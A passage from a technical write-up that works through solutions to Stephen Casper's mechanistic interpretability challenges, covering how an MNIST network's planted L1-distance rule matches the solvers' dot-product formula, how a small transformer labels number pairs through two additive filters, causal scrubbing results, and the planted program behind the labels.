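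Causal scrubbing also cannot tell which of two features a neuron detects if they always vary together in the data, because both permit the same swaps. Redwood Research adds that the method will not reject a hypothesis that confuses two features that are only highly correlated. A successful scrubbing test on MNIST therefore could not show whether the network computes the solvers' dot product or another quantity that ranks the images in nearly the same order, such as the one the planted rule uses.

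### Why a distance and a dot product give the same answer

Casper has since made the planted rule public. It gives label 1 to images at a small or large L1 distance from the clue image, and label 0 to images at a medium distance. The L1 distance between two images is the sum of the absolute differences between their pixels:

L1 = Σ |x − c|

Here x is a pixel of the input and c is the pixel of the clue image in the same place, both on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The solvers' formula has no absolute values and, at first sight, measures something else. To see why it works, suppose that the clue pixel is either completely black or completely white:

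- If c = 0, the difference is |x − 0| = x.
- If c = 1, the difference is |x − 1| = 1 − x.

A single expression covers both cases:

|x − c| = c + x − 2xc = c − 2x(c − ½)

Setting c to 0 gives x, and setting it to 1 gives 1 − x. Nothing here requires x to be black or white. Because the expression is symmetric in x and c, it also holds when x is 0 or 1 and c is gray. Summing over all 784 pixels, and writing C for the total brightness of the clue image and s for the solvers' score on this scale, gives

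L1 = C − 2s, where s = Σ x(c − ½)

C is the same for every input, so the distance is a constant minus twice the score and falls as the score rises. A band of medium distances corresponds exactly to a band of medium scores, so a rule with two cutoffs on one quantity can be rewritten as a rule with two cutoffs on the other.

This also helps to explain why a neural network could learn the rule so well. A neuron computes a dot product of its inputs and fixed weights, while a sum of 784 absolute values would seem to need many nonlinear steps. With a black-and-white template, the absolute values disappear and the distance becomes a weighted sum of the input's pixels, so the only nonlinear part left is the comparison with two cutoffs. The planted rule has one template, and the reversed clue that the solvers treated as a second template is at the far end of the same distance scale. If the clue has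 only black and white pixels, its reverse is 784 units away, the largest distance possible. In terms of the planted rule, the 48 neurons detect images near the clue and the 31 neurons detect images far from it.

### What gray pixels change

The identity fails only at positions where the input and the clue are both gray. If they are both 0.5, the true difference is 0 but the expression gives 0.5. In general, the correction for one pixel is

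2 · min(x, c) · (1 − max(x, c))

which is zero when either pixel is black or white and never exceeds 0.5. Calling the sum of these corrections G, the exact relation is

L1 = C − 2s − G

For any input, G is at most half the number of gray pixels in the clue image. MNIST also has few gray pixels. Variance Explained's *Exploring handwritten digit classification* plotted the pixel values of 10,000 training images and found that most pixels are blank, another group are at full strength, and relatively few are in between. It suggests that replacing every pixel with 0 or 1 would lose very little information.

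A correction that was the same for every image would not change the labels, because Heimersheim and Hobbhahn fitted their thresholds to the network, so the thresholds would already include it. Only the variation in G from image to image can make the formula and the planted rule disagree. The effect of this variation depends on how many images lie close to a cutoff, and finding that number requires converting the solvers' thresholds to distances.

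### The thresholds as distances

The solvers' thresholds apply to input images on the 0 to 255 scale and a clue image on the 0 to 1 scale, so dividing the thresholds by 255 puts them on the scale used in the derivation. The relation L1 = C − 2s then gives the L1 distance, without the correction for gray pixels.

| Threshold on the score | Score with all pixels from 0 to 1 | Distance from the clue image |
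|---|---|---|
| −7,762 | −30.4 | C + 60.9 |
| −17,305 | −67.9 | C + 135.7 |

Images get label 0 when their distance from the clue image is between C + 60.9 and C + 135.7, where C is the clue's total brightness. This band is about 75 units wide. Readers can compute C from the clue, which is the seventh image in the MNIST training set.

The thresholds also show how much the labels depend on the amount of ink in an image. The score is the brightness on the clue's stroke (the overlap, Σ xc) minus half the image's total brightness (the ink, Σ x), so the distance is

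L1 = C + ink − 2 · overlap

and an image gets label 0 when ink − 2 · overlap is between 60.9 and 135.7. *MNIST mean and std*, a post on a DeepLearning.AI forum, gives the average pixel in the training set as 0.1307. Multiplied by 784, this means the average image has an ink total of about 102. An average image that misses the clue's stroke entirely would therefore be in the label 0 band, fairly close to the middle.

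The following made-up images show how ink and overlap work against each other.

| Image | Ink | Overlap | Ink − 2 · overlap | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average weight, misses the stroke | 102 | 0 | 102 | 0 |
| Average weight, partly on the stroke | 102 | 30 | 42 | 1 |
| Very thin, misses the stroke | 55 | 0 | 55 | 1 |
| Very heavy, barely touches the stroke | 170 | 10 | 150 | 1 |

The very thin image gets label 1 even though it shares no bright pixels with the clue, and a completely black image would too. Both the formula and the planted rule have this property, so it is not an error by the solvers. But a rule based on ink alone, with no template, might therefore match many of the labels, and Heimersheim and Hobbhahn do not report how such a rule would do. Their counts give one baseline, a rule that always answers 1, which would agree with the formula on about 52% of images. Their visualizations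 of single neurons are the best evidence that the network uses the template as well as the ink.

### How well the formula matches the planted rule

The published agreement is 96.2% between the network and the formula, and 95.58% between the network and the planted rule. These figures don't directly measure agreement between the formula and the planted rule, but together they limit its possible values. Because there are only two labels, the formula and the planted rule disagree exactly where one of them matches the network and the other does not.

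The formula differs from the network on 3.8% of images, and the planted rule differs from the network on 4.42%. If these two sets of images don't overlap, the formula and the planted rule disagree on 3.8 + 4.42 = 8.22% of images. If the smaller set lies entirely inside the larger one, they disagree on only 4.42 − 3.8 = 0.62%. They therefore agree on between about 92% and 99% of images, provided both rates hold on the same images.

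Casper's accuracy figure and the solvers' counts probably come from different images. Casper measured 95.58% on the 10,000 test images, while the solvers' counts add up to the 60,000 images in the training set, 50,000 of which the network trained on. Networks are usually more accurate on examples they trained on, so the table shows how the range changes if the network's accuracy on the solvers' 60,000 images was higher than 95.58%.

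| Network's accuracy on the 60,000 images | Agreement between formula and planted rule |
|---|---|
| 95.58% | 91.8% to 99.4% |
| 97% | 93.2% to 99.2% |
| 99% | 95.2% to 97.2% |
| 100% | 96.2% |

A more accurate network would narrow the range but weaken the solvers' suggestion that the network's errors account for the 3.8% of mismatches. If the network were 99% accurate on the images the solvers used, its errors could account for at most 1 of the 3.8 percentage points, and the rest would have to come from the formula.

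The derivation makes the lower end of each range unlikely. The formula and the planted rule measure nearly the same quantity, so most images on which the network disagrees with one should be images on which it disagrees with both. The exact cutoffs remain uncertain because Casper describes the distances only as small, medium and large, and the solvers had to estimate the cutoffs from the network's labels, some of which are wrong.

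Small errors in a cutoff matter because the images are packed closely together. About 29,000 images lie in a band 75 units wide, or nearly 390 per unit of distance if they are spread evenly. Moving one cutoff by one unit would then change about 0.65% of all labels. If the gray-pixel correction differed from its average by one unit for a typical image, the formula and the planted rule would disagree on about 390 images at each cutoff, or 1.3% of the dataset in total. The formula could therefore have the right form and still miss the top of the range. Running both rules on the same images would measure the disagreement directly.

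Heimersheim and Hobbhahn recovered the template, the fact that both ends of the scale get label 1, and a quantity that ranks MNIST images almost exactly as the planted distance does. They did not identify the planted quantity as an L1 distance, and they could not easily have distinguished it from a dot product by testing the network's labels. This matters little in practice, because the gray-pixel correction has the same upper limit for every input. If the cutoffs match, both rules would give the same label even to a photograph or random noise, unless it fell near a boundary. Whether the network would also agree on such inputs is uncertain, because the solvers tested its mechanism only on handwritten digits.

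## Finding how the transformer labels pairs of numbers

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained the transformer by studying a simplified copy in which the attention weights are the same for every input. This copy computes two scores for each pair of numbers (x, y) and outputs 1 only if both scores are high enough. Each score is a number that depends only on x plus a number that depends only on y.

They first looked for patterns in the attention weights and in the matrices that produce them (the QK circuits), and found nothing obvious. They also tried attention result patching, which replaces attention's output for one input with its output for another, and they switched off neurons in the MLP. These attempts presumably took part of the roughly 24 working hours they estimate for each puzzle. They made progress only when they turned to the embeddings.

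### Freezing the attention weights

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn replaced the attention weights in each of the eight heads with that head's average weights over all 12,769 pairs. This fixed-attention model gives the same label as the full model on 92.9% of pairs. It labels 92.7% of pairs correctly, compared with 98.6% for the full model.

They found 92.9% surprisingly high and concluded that attention does not play a large role. But freezing attention changes the labels of about 907 pairs and raises the number of wrong labels from 174 in the full model to about 932. Since every changed label goes either from right to wrong or from wrong to right, freezing must make about 830 correct labels wrong and correct about 75 others. The network clearly relies on its varying attention for some pairs.

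### The internal state as a sum of two vectors

Freezing attention makes the rest of the analysis much easier, because x and y can then no longer affect each other before the MLP. To see this, write x as a list of 114 numbers, all zero except for a single 1 at the position of the chosen number, and do the same for y. If E is the embedding matrix, and p₁ and p₂ are the vectors that mark the first two positions, the starting vectors there are

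e₁ = E x + p₁

e₂ = E y + p₂

Let m̄ stand for an average attention weight. Putting e₁ and e₂ into the earlier formula for the residual stream after attention gives

r_mid = constant + W_A x + W_B y

W_A = Σ over heads h of m̄_h1 V_h E

W_B = Σ over heads h of m̄_h2 V_h E

The constant collects every term that is the same for all pairs:

constant = e₃ + Σ over heads h of (m̄_h1 V_h p₁ + m̄_h2 V_h p₂ + m̄_h3 V_h e₃)

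W_A has 128 rows and 114 columns. Because x contains a single 1, multiplying W_A by x picks out one column. W_A is therefore a lookup table with a 128-number vector for each possible value of x, and W_B is a second table for y. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn call the result an "extended embedding", since the fixed-attention model only looks up two vectors and adds them before its MLP.

The same derivation fails for the full model, because the vector that x contributes there can change with y.

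### Two directions that separate the labels

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn next applied PCA to r_mid, the state after attention, and plotted the first two components for every pair, colored by the model's label. They write that they were "very surprised" to see the labels already clearly separated. The network had therefore mostly sorted the pairs before the MLP, with its 1,024 neurons, ran.

The pairs with label 1 lay in one corner of the plot, and two straight lines were enough to separate them from the rest. The lines gave the solvers two directions in the 128-dimensional state, which they named α and β. Their rule gives a pair label 1 if it lies far enough along both α and β. This rule agrees with the full model's labels on 97.4% of pairs, and the same kind of rule agrees with the fixed-attention model's labels on 97.9%.

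### From directions to filters

A direction in the internal state doesn't mean much to a reader who wants to know what the network does with x and y. The sum derived above translates it. The position of a pair along α is the dot product of α with r_mid:

α · r_mid = constant + α · (W_A x) + α · (W_B y)

The middle term depends only on x, and the last term only on y. Call them f_α(x) and g_α(y), and do the same for β. The whole labeling rule is then

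label 1 if f_α(x) + g_α(y) > t_α and f_β(x) + g_β(y) > t_β, and label 0 otherwise

The thresholds t_α and t_β come from the two lines on the PCA plot. A pair gets label 1 only if it satisfies both halves of the rule.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose both thresholds are 0. Let f_α be 3 for x = 20 and −4 for x = 21, and let f_β be −1 for x = 20 and 0 for x = 21. Let g_α be 1 for y = 50 and 2 for y = 90, and let g_β be −2 for y = 50 and 3 for y = 90.

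| Pair | Filter α | Filter β | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 50) | 3 + 1 = 4, pass | −1 − 2 = −3, fail | 0 |
| (20, 90) | 3 + 2 = 5, pass | −1 + 3 = 2, pass | 1 |
| (21, 50) | −4 + 1 = −3, fail | 0 − 2 = −2, fail | 0 |
| (21, 90) | −4 + 2 = −2, fail | 0 + 3 = 3, pass | 0 |

Neighboring values of x can behave very differently because each has its own entry in the table. A single very low entry, such as f_α(21), can give a whole row of the grid the label 0.

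Heimersheim and Hobbhahn plotted the four real lists of numbers and saw a few simple features. The clearest is that g_β is negative for low values of y and positive for high ones, so the β filter makes label 1 more likely when y is large.

The filters can't represent every function of x and y. A single filter can't pass (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) while failing (x₁, y₂) and (x₂, y₁), because f(x₁) + f(x₂) + g(y₁) + g(y₂) would have to be both greater than 2t and at most 2t. One filter therefore can't produce a checkerboard pattern, even on a 2-by-2 piece of the grid. Two filters combined can produce some of these patterns, but they still can't produce most labelings of the grid. The filters fit the fixed-attention model well because its label 1 regions happen to have a suitable shape.

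### What the MLP adds

The unembedding can only compare a weighted sum of the state with a cutoff, which amounts to drawing one straight line on the PCA plot. One line cannot separate a corner from the rest of the plot, so the MLP has to reshape the data so that one line is enough. When Heimersheim and Hobbhahn applied PCA to the state after the MLP, a straight line did separate the labels. They also made animations that added the MLP's output gradually, or one neuron at a time, and the corner opened out into two groups on either side of a line.

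They did not think that this was a particularly impressive thing for an MLP to do. The arithmetic supports them. Let u be a pair's position along α minus the threshold for α, and v its position along β minus the threshold for β. Label 1 requires both to be positive, which is the same as requiring the smaller of the two to be positive. A single ReLU neuron can compute this:

min(u, v) = u − max(0, u − v)

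The neuron subtracts the difference when u is larger, which leaves v, and stays at zero when v is larger, which leaves u. The residual stream already carries u past the MLP, so one neuron out of 1,024 would be enough in principle. The real network uses many neurons and only approximates this calculation, which mattered when the solvers pushed its internal state outside the normal range.

### How well the filters fit the full model

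The agreement figures compare several different labelings.

| First labeling | Second labeling | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | True labels | 98.6% |
| Fixed-attention model | True labels | 92.7% |
| Fixed-attention model | Full model | 92.9% |
| Two directions in the full model's state | Full model | 97.4% |
| Two filters | Fixed-attention model | 97.9% |
| Two filters | Full model | 91.5% |

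The fourth and last rows show that the account explains how the full model gets from its internal state to a label better than it explains how the model gets from the two numbers to that state. A pair's position along two directions predicts the full model's label on 97.4% of pairs when the position is taken from the full model itself, but on 91.5% when it is computed from f(x) + g(y).

The errors from freezing attention and the errors from using only two filters hardly cancel. The filters differ from the fixed-attention model on 2.1% of pairs, and the fixed-attention model differs from the full model on 7.1%. If these two sets of pairs didn't overlap, the filters would differ from the full model on 9.2% of pairs. They agree with it on 91.5%, so they actually differ on 8.5%.

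Heimersheim and Hobbhahn hypothesize that the 7.1% arises because the varying attention slightly changes how the network mixes the vectors for x and y, and the rest of the network has learned to correct for these changes. Freezing attention would then cause errors even if the variation never did anything useful, because the network would still apply the corrections. They suspect that a transformer trained with constant attention from the start could do the task almost as well, but they did not train one to test this.

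If freezing attention shifts each pair's state by a small amount, the mistakes should be pairs that were already close to a threshold. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn plotted the filter values of the misclassified pairs to check this. As expected, the mistakes at the bottom and right of the grid were close to the threshold for α, and those at the top left were close to the threshold for β. However, this would also happen if the varying attention carried useful information about exactly where a pair lies, since losing that information would matter most near a threshold. They say that the plot does not prove their hypothesis. *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* later traced most of the lost agreement to two of the eight heads.

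### Four lists of numbers against 12,769 labels

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn write that the network "basically just learns the shapes by heart". They say it memorizes the data in compressed form, with at least 91.5% of it fitting into four vectors of 114 numbers, f_α, g_α, f_β and g_β. Only 452 of these 456 numbers matter, because 113 never appears as x or y. The vectors summarize 12,769 labels, or about 28 labels per number.

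This ratio makes the compression look better than it is, because a label is a single yes or no, while an entry in a list can have many decimal places. Counting bits gives a fairer comparison. The label table takes 12,769 bits. To reproduce a filter, we need only the order in which g ranks the 113 values of y and, for each x, the number of top-ranked values that pass. The ranking takes about 612 bits and the 113 cutoffs about 772, so two filters take at most about 2,770 bits, a little over a fifth of the size of the table.

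The filters also don't account for the 8.5% of pairs (about 1,085) on which they disagree with the full model. Listing these exceptions would take about 5,350 more bits if they were scattered at random, nearly twice as many as the filters themselves take. Many of them lie near a threshold, so a cleverer list could be shorter. The filters capture a lot of the structure in the labels, but they are a much longer description than Casper's planted program, which fits in about a dozen lines.

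Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also describe the four vectors as two rank-1 matrices. In a rank-1 matrix, every row is a multiple of the same row. Adding a number for x to a number for y usually gives a matrix of rank 2, so the description is slightly wrong, but this does not affect their results.

### Shifting the internal state

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn then tested this explanation. If the label depends on two positions and two thresholds, then after r_mid is changed, the point's new location on the PCA plot should predict its new label. They added a random 128-number vector to the fixed-attention model's state for every pair, increased the vector's length from 0 to 10, and checked whether points changed label as they crossed the original lines. They did this with two random vectors, then repeated the test with shifts along α and β.

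The predictions held for small shifts and failed quickly for large ones. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn thought this was reasonable, because large shifts give the MLP inputs that never occurred in training, and it approximates the corner rule only on the training inputs.

A random shift mostly tests the other 126 directions. On average, a random vector in 128 dimensions has only 2/128 of its squared length in any given plane, so a shift of length 10 moves a point by about 1.25 on the PCA plot and by almost 10 in directions the plot does not show. If a label changes without the point crossing a line, that is evidence that those directions can matter when they take unusual values. Large shifts along α and β also failed, so the two-filter rule describes the network well only near its normal operating range. This does not affect the labels for the network's 12,769 possible inputs, but it does affect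 how far the explanation can predict the effects of editing the network.

The solvers also checked their translation from directions to filters. They picked pairs with the same α filter value and confirmed that these lie on a line parallel to the α boundary in the PCA plot, then did the same for β. The match was exact, as it had to be, because in the fixed-attention model the filter value is the position along the direction, apart from a constant. The test would have caught a programming mistake, but it could hardly have given evidence against their explanation.

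### Causal scrubbing on the transformer

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's strictest test was causal scrubbing, the method they had also used on the image network. Here they rewrote the 128 numbers of r_mid as 128 PCA coordinates. The first coordinate plays the role of α and the second that of β. They then replaced coordinates with values from other pairs wherever their account says the swap should not change the label. Their account allows four kinds of swap:

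- **Other directions.** Replace the remaining 126 coordinates with values from any other pair, since only α and β should matter.
- **Same side.** Replace a pair's α value with another value on the same side of the α threshold, and do the same for β, since only passing or failing should matter.
- **Free α.** Where a pair fails the β filter, replace its α value with any value, since the label should be 0 regardless.
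- **Free β.** Where a pair fails the α filter, replace its β value with any value, for the same reason.

The last two swaps can interfere with each other. Suppose a pair fails both filters, and a free α swap gives it an α value that passes. If the program still treats the pair as failing α, it might then swap in a β value that also passes. The pair would then pass both filters, even though its label should still be 0 under the account. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn warn that anyone who applies both swaps has to recompute, after the first swap, which filters the pair passes.

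| Swaps applied | Full model | Fixed-attention model |
|---|---|---|
| Other directions | 97.1% | 91.2% |
| Other directions, but keeping the third coordinate | 99.3% | 92.6% |
| Other directions, same side | 94.1% | 89.1% |
| Other directions, free α | 96.6% | 91.1% |
| Other directions, free β | 96.2% | 91.0% |
| Other directions, same side, free α | 94.0% | 89.0% |
| Other directions, same side, free β | 94.4% | 89.3% |
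| All four | 94.1% | 88.8% |

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn describe these percentages as agreement with the true labels, with a maximum of 98.6% for the full model and 92.9% for the fixed-attention model. They conclude from these maximums that the four swaps together lower agreement by only about 4 percentage points in each model.

### Which labels the percentages refer to

The second row of the table does not fit this description. The full model agrees with the true labels on 98.6% of pairs, and a version with 125 coordinates taken from other pairs scores 99.3%. If both figures referred to the true labels, the swaps would have roughly halved the network's error rate. That is possible, but it would be odd for randomly replaced activations to make a network more accurate.

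The percentages much more likely measure agreement with the full model's own labels. The fixed-attention model's maximum of 92.9% supports this, because it matches that model's agreement with the full model, while its agreement with the true labels is 92.7%. The solvers also define performance in their summary as the share of labels identical to those of the unmodified full model, and they had scored the swaps on the image network the same way in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges EIS VII*.

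With this baseline, the full model's maximum is 100%, and all four swaps together cost 5.9 points instead of 4.5. The table also shows where the loss comes from:

| Step | Agreement with the full model's labels | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| No swaps | 100% | |
| Keep three coordinates | 99.3% | 0.7 |
| Keep only α and β | 97.1% | 2.2 |
| Keep only which side of each threshold | 94.1% | 3.0 |
| Allow the free α and free β swaps as well | 94.1% | 0.0 |

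The last step is the best evidence for the AND rule. Once the solvers had reduced each filter to pass or fail, they could let one filter take any value whenever a pair failed the other without lowering agreement. Agreement varies by a few tenths of a point from one combination to another (adding the free β swap raises it from 94.1% to 94.4%), so a very small drop would not be detectable.

The 2.2 points in the middle of the table come from the third coordinate, which the two-filter account leaves out. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn expected that using more PCA directions would give additional filters. A third filter might improve the account, although the figures do not show whether it would combine with the others through the same AND.

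The two directions agree with the full model's labels on 97.4% of pairs. The same rough calculation as for the image network gives 0.974² + 0.026² = 94.9%, close to the 94.1% that the solvers measured, so scrubbing adds little error beyond that of the two straight lines.

The fixed-attention column measures how often the scrubbed fixed-attention model agrees with the full model. Its maximum stays at 92.9%, so the four swaps lowered agreement by 4.1 points, as the solvers said. The swaps must have changed at least 4.1% of the fixed-attention model's labels, but they could have changed more, because some may have restored the full model's answer where freezing the attention had made the label wrong.

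The scrubbing also tests only half of the account. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn chose the replacement values by a pair's actual position along α and β. They point out that choosing them by the filter value, f(x) + g(y), would also have tested the step from the two numbers to the internal state, but they did not try it. The 94.1% for the full model is therefore evidence that its MLP combines two directions roughly as they describe, but not that the model computes those directions by adding a number for x to a number for y. The best figure for that second claim is the 91.5% agreement between the filters and the full model.

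### The mistakes near the curved boundaries

Casper thought that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had made a strong case that the network's labels depend almost entirely on the embeddings, with a simple function in the MLP and very little contribution from attention. His main criticism of the explanation itself was that it does not show why the network's mistakes are concentrated near the curved parts of the boundary. The network had learned the irregular horizontal bars in the grid very well, and he wanted to know why the curved parts were harder to learn.

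The form of the filters may partly explain where the mistakes occur. A horizontal bar depends mostly on x, so the network needs only one high or low enough entry in the lists for each row, and about 56 training pairs in that row all push the entry the same way. Where a boundary crosses a row, the entry for x has to be accurate enough to put the switch in label between the right two neighboring values of y. The network trained on only half of the pairs, so on average about two unseen pairs lie right beside each switch, and their labels depend on exactly where the network puts it. This would explain why mistakes gather around boundaries that cross the rows, but not why curved stretches would be harder than straight ones.

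## The planted number rule and how much of it could be recovered

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not find the program behind the transformer's labels, and they argued that nobody could recover it from the network. Casper published the program in his retrospective the following month. It is short enough to work through by hand, so readers can check the solvers' argument and re-examine the mistakes near the curved boundaries.

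### The program

The program takes x and y and keeps a running total z, which starts at 0.

1. If x² < 200√y, add 3 to z.
2. If y² < 600√x, subtract 2.
3. Round x^1.5 down to a whole number and find the remainder after dividing by 8. Add that remainder, then subtract 5.
4. If y < 133 − x and z is now below −3, add 5.5.
5. If z is negative the label is 0, and otherwise it is 1.

The program is easier to follow with a letter for each of its parts:

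- a is true when x² < 200√y, which is the same as y > x⁴ / 40,000.
- b is true when y² < 600√x, which is the same as y < 24.5 · x^(1/4), roughly.
- d is true when y < 133 − x.
- r is the remainder from step 3, a whole number from 0 to 7.

If a and b count as 1 when true and 0 when false, the total before step 4 is

z₀ = 3a − 2b + r − 5

Step 4 affects only totals of −4 or lower, and only where d is true. Adding 5.5 lifts −4 and −5 above zero but leaves −6 and −7 below it. The whole program therefore reduces to one line:

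label 1 if z₀ ≥ 0, or if d is true and z₀ is −4 or −5

In the grid of all pairs, x sets the row and y sets the column. Since r depends only on x, it is the same across each row. The table gives the label for each combination of a and b, where "d" means the label is 1 if d is true and 0 if it is false.

| r | Neither a nor b | a only | b only | Both | In words | Number of rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
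| 0 | d | 0 | 0 | d | d, and a and b match | 14 |
| 1 | d | 0 | 0 | 0 | d, with neither a nor b | 18 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | d | 0 | a only, or b only together with d | 11 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | d | 0 | same as r = 2 | 11 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | simply a | 22 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | a, or not b | 12 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | same as r = 5 | 14 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | always 1 | 11 |

### Three rows by hand

*Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* lists where the labels change in three example rows, 111, 30 and 16. The simplified program gives the same answers.

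In row 111, 111^1.5 is about 1,169.5, which rounds down to 1,169 = 8 × 146 + 1, so r = 1. The label is 1 only where d is true and both a and b are false. In this row, d is true only when y is at most 21, and b is false only when y is at least 80, so every label in the row is 0.

**Row 30.** 30^1.5 is about 164.3, and 164 = 8 × 20 + 4, so r = 4 and the label is a. The condition 900 < 200√y means √y > 4.5, or y > 20.25, so the label is 0 up to y = 20 and 1 from y = 21.

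In row 16, r = 0 because 16^1.5 is exactly 64, so the label is 1 where d is true and a and b match. Here d is true for every y. Condition a, 256 < 200√y, is true from y = 2, and condition b, y² < 2,400, is true up to y = 48. The label is therefore 0 for y = 0 and 1, where only b is true; 1 for y = 2 to 48, where both are true; and 0 from y = 49, where only a is true.

### Ninety switches

A switch is a place in a row where the label changes between one value of y and the next. Row 111 has none, row 30 has one and row 16 has two. Repeating this for all 113 rows gives the full count.

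| Pattern from left to right | Rows | Switches |
|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 32 | 0 |
| All 1 | 11 | 0 |
| 0, then 1 | 36 | 36 |
| 1, then 0 | 14 | 14 |
| 0, then 1, then 0 | 11 | 22 |
| 1, then 0, then 1 | 9 | 18 |
| Total | 113 | 90 |

Of the 90 switches, 37 come from the curve for a, 37 from the curve for b, and 16 from the diagonal line for d.

The horizontal bars come from r. From one row to the next, x^1.5 grows by about 1.5√x. Near x = 28 this is about 8 per row, so r stays at 4 from row 26 to row 31. Near x = 64 the growth is about 12, so r alternates between 0 and 4 from row 60 to row 68. Near x = 100 it is about 15, one less than 16, so r falls by one per row. Rows 98 to 105 have r = 2, 1, 0, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3. Row 100 is therefore all 0 and row 101 is all 1. A simple formula produces all the bars, but they look irregular because the growth keeps changing.

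### Recovering the program from the true labels alone

The commenter who asked what the transformer was for had a point, because you can reconstruct most of the program from Casper's picture of the true labels without running the network.

Rows 23 to 34 all change from 0 to 1 exactly once, and the switch moves steadily to the right. Row 40 follows the same curve. The switch is at 20.5 in row 30 and at 64.5 in row 40. If the curve has the form y = x^k / K, the two rows give

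k = ln(64.5 / 20.5) / ln(40 / 30) ≈ 3.98

The true curve could cross anywhere between two neighboring columns, so these rows are consistent with any k from 3.87 to 4.10. The only whole or half number in that range is 4.

With k = 4, the same kind of reasoning bounds K. Row 40 has label 0 at y = 64, so 40⁴ / K is at least 64 and K is at most 40,000. In row 36, a becomes true between y = 41 and y = 42, so 36⁴ / K is less than 42 and K is more than 39,990. Assuming K is a round number gives y = x⁴ / 40,000, which is the planted condition a with both sides squared.

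The same method recovers the second curve. The label changes between y = 61 and 62 in row 41, and between y = 78 and 79 in row 103. The exponent of x must therefore lie between 0.249 and 0.281, which suggests 1/4. With that exponent, rows 41 and 79 limit y² / √x on the curve to between 599.6 and 600.3. For the diagonal, the label changes from 1 to 0 after y = 60, 52 and 24 in rows 72, 80 and 108, and x + y is 132 just before each change.

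The formula for r is much harder to guess. A solver who suspected a remainder, which is natural in a setup borrowed from modular addition, could test candidates by brute force. Combining the powers 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 with every divisor from 2 to 20 gives only 114 candidates. For each one, the solver would group the 12,769 pairs by remainder and by whether a, b and d are true. The correct candidate would leave a single label in every group, while a wrong one would almost certainly leave both labels in at least one group.

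All this looks easier in hindsight than it was, because the solver would have to think of rounding a power of x down and taking a remainder, and nothing in the picture clearly points to those steps. In forum comments posted as scasper, Casper argues that interpretability research needs automated ways to generate candidate programs, and he points to existing work on program synthesis, which searches for a program that fits given examples. The transformer puzzle with its hint is close to a textbook case of that problem.

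Some details of the program could not be recovered even from perfect labels. In the table, r = 2 and r = 3 always give the same label, as do r = 5 and r = 6. The 5.5 in step 4 could be any number that is at least 5 and less than 6. A solver could at best find a program equivalent to Casper's, which he would presumably have accepted.

### The argument that the network does not contain the program

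In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn argue that the network mostly memorized its training pairs, because four lists of numbers, with no equation, capture most of what it does. In their view, it labels other points by interpolating from the labels of nearby training points, and it never learned the program, so the program can't be read from the weights. They don't consider this a great loss, because they don't expect the program to improve predictions of what the network does.

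Casper found this a strong case and wrote that he saw little reasonable room for improvement. The steps can be tested separately with the published program, and some are stronger than others.

**Most of the network's behavior fits into four lists.** The 91.5% agreement between the two filters and the full model supports this as a description. But the lists don't tell us whether the network learned the equations, because each comparison in the program is itself a filter, with a term for x, a term for y and a threshold:

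a: −x⁴ / 40,000 + y > 0

b: 600√x − y² > 0

d: (133 − x) − y > 0

Because the network looks up a separate vector for each token, even a network that had perfectly learned the curve for *a* would store it as two lists of numbers, one for *x* and one for *y*. The test is whether those numbers follow the planted curves. The solvers plotted their lists and reported only rough features. The analyst who studied the network later looked for the curves and found some traces of them.

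Two filters can reproduce the true labels almost perfectly. One passes every y to the right of a cutoff and the other passes every y to the left of a cutoff, with both cutoffs chosen separately for each row. The pairs that pass both filters form a single unbroken stretch in each row. Every pattern in the table of rows has this shape except "1, then 0, then 1", which occurs in nine rows. The best cutoffs mislabel 41 pairs in those nine rows and none elsewhere, so they agree with 99.7% of the true labels, compared with 98.6% for the full model. Two such filters would fit any other grid made of unbroken stretches equally well, even if a different program had produced it, so a good fit is weak evidence that the network learned this program.

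If the network memorized and interpolated, it must have interpolated along the rows, from one y to the next, treating each x separately. A network that labeled a pair from its neighbors in every direction on the grid would do badly on one-row bars such as row 101, which is all 1 directly below a row of all 0. But *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* reports that the network makes no mistakes on rows with a single label.

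Even interpolation requires some learning. The transformer receives the integers as separate tokens with no built-in order, so it has to learn from the training labels that neighboring columns, such as 20 and 21, behave alike. In the comments on *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge 2*, the analyst suggests that interpolation and a coherent algorithm may be compatible here, with the network learning which pattern each row follows and interpolating only the cutoff points. This explanation fits the errors better than memorization does, although it is a weaker claim than the one the analyst set out to prove.

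A solver cannot recover a component that computes x^1.5 and divides by 8 if the network never learned one. The network doesn't need one, because x has only 113 values and the network can store the right behavior for each. The solvers found no sign that it does anything else.

The network might still help someone find the program, because its own labels are nearly all correct and so contain most of the evidence that the true labels do. Suppose the network puts the switch two columns too far left or right in each of rows 30 and 40. The estimated exponent for the first curve would then lie between 3.55 and 4.45, which still points to 4 for a solver who expects a whole number, and the dozen neighboring rows would narrow it further. The row patterns are even more reliable, since the network gets every one-color row right. A solver who had never seen the hint could run the network on all 12,769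 pairs and try the reconstruction from the previous section on the result, with more noise near the boundaries. That would be behavioral probing, and the solver would still need to guess the form of r. The solvers' argument shows that the program isn't written in the weights, but it leaves open whether probing the network this way could lead someone to the program.

Based on the published figures, the program is the best known short predictor of the network's labels. It agrees with the full model on 98.6% of pairs, more often than either the two filters or the two directions do.

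The solvers' remark is still reasonable in one sense. They already had the true labels from the hint, and the program adds nothing to a complete table of its outputs. The program also can't predict which 174 pairs the network gets wrong or what happens when somebody changes an activation, which only an account of the mechanism could do.

### Why the mistakes fall beside the curves

The form of the filters already suggested part of an answer to Casper's open question about the curves. A bar depends only on x, and the program shows that it does so through r, while the network has to place each switch between the right two values of y. The fuller answer below is an inference from the program and the published error counts, not a result from any of the analyses.

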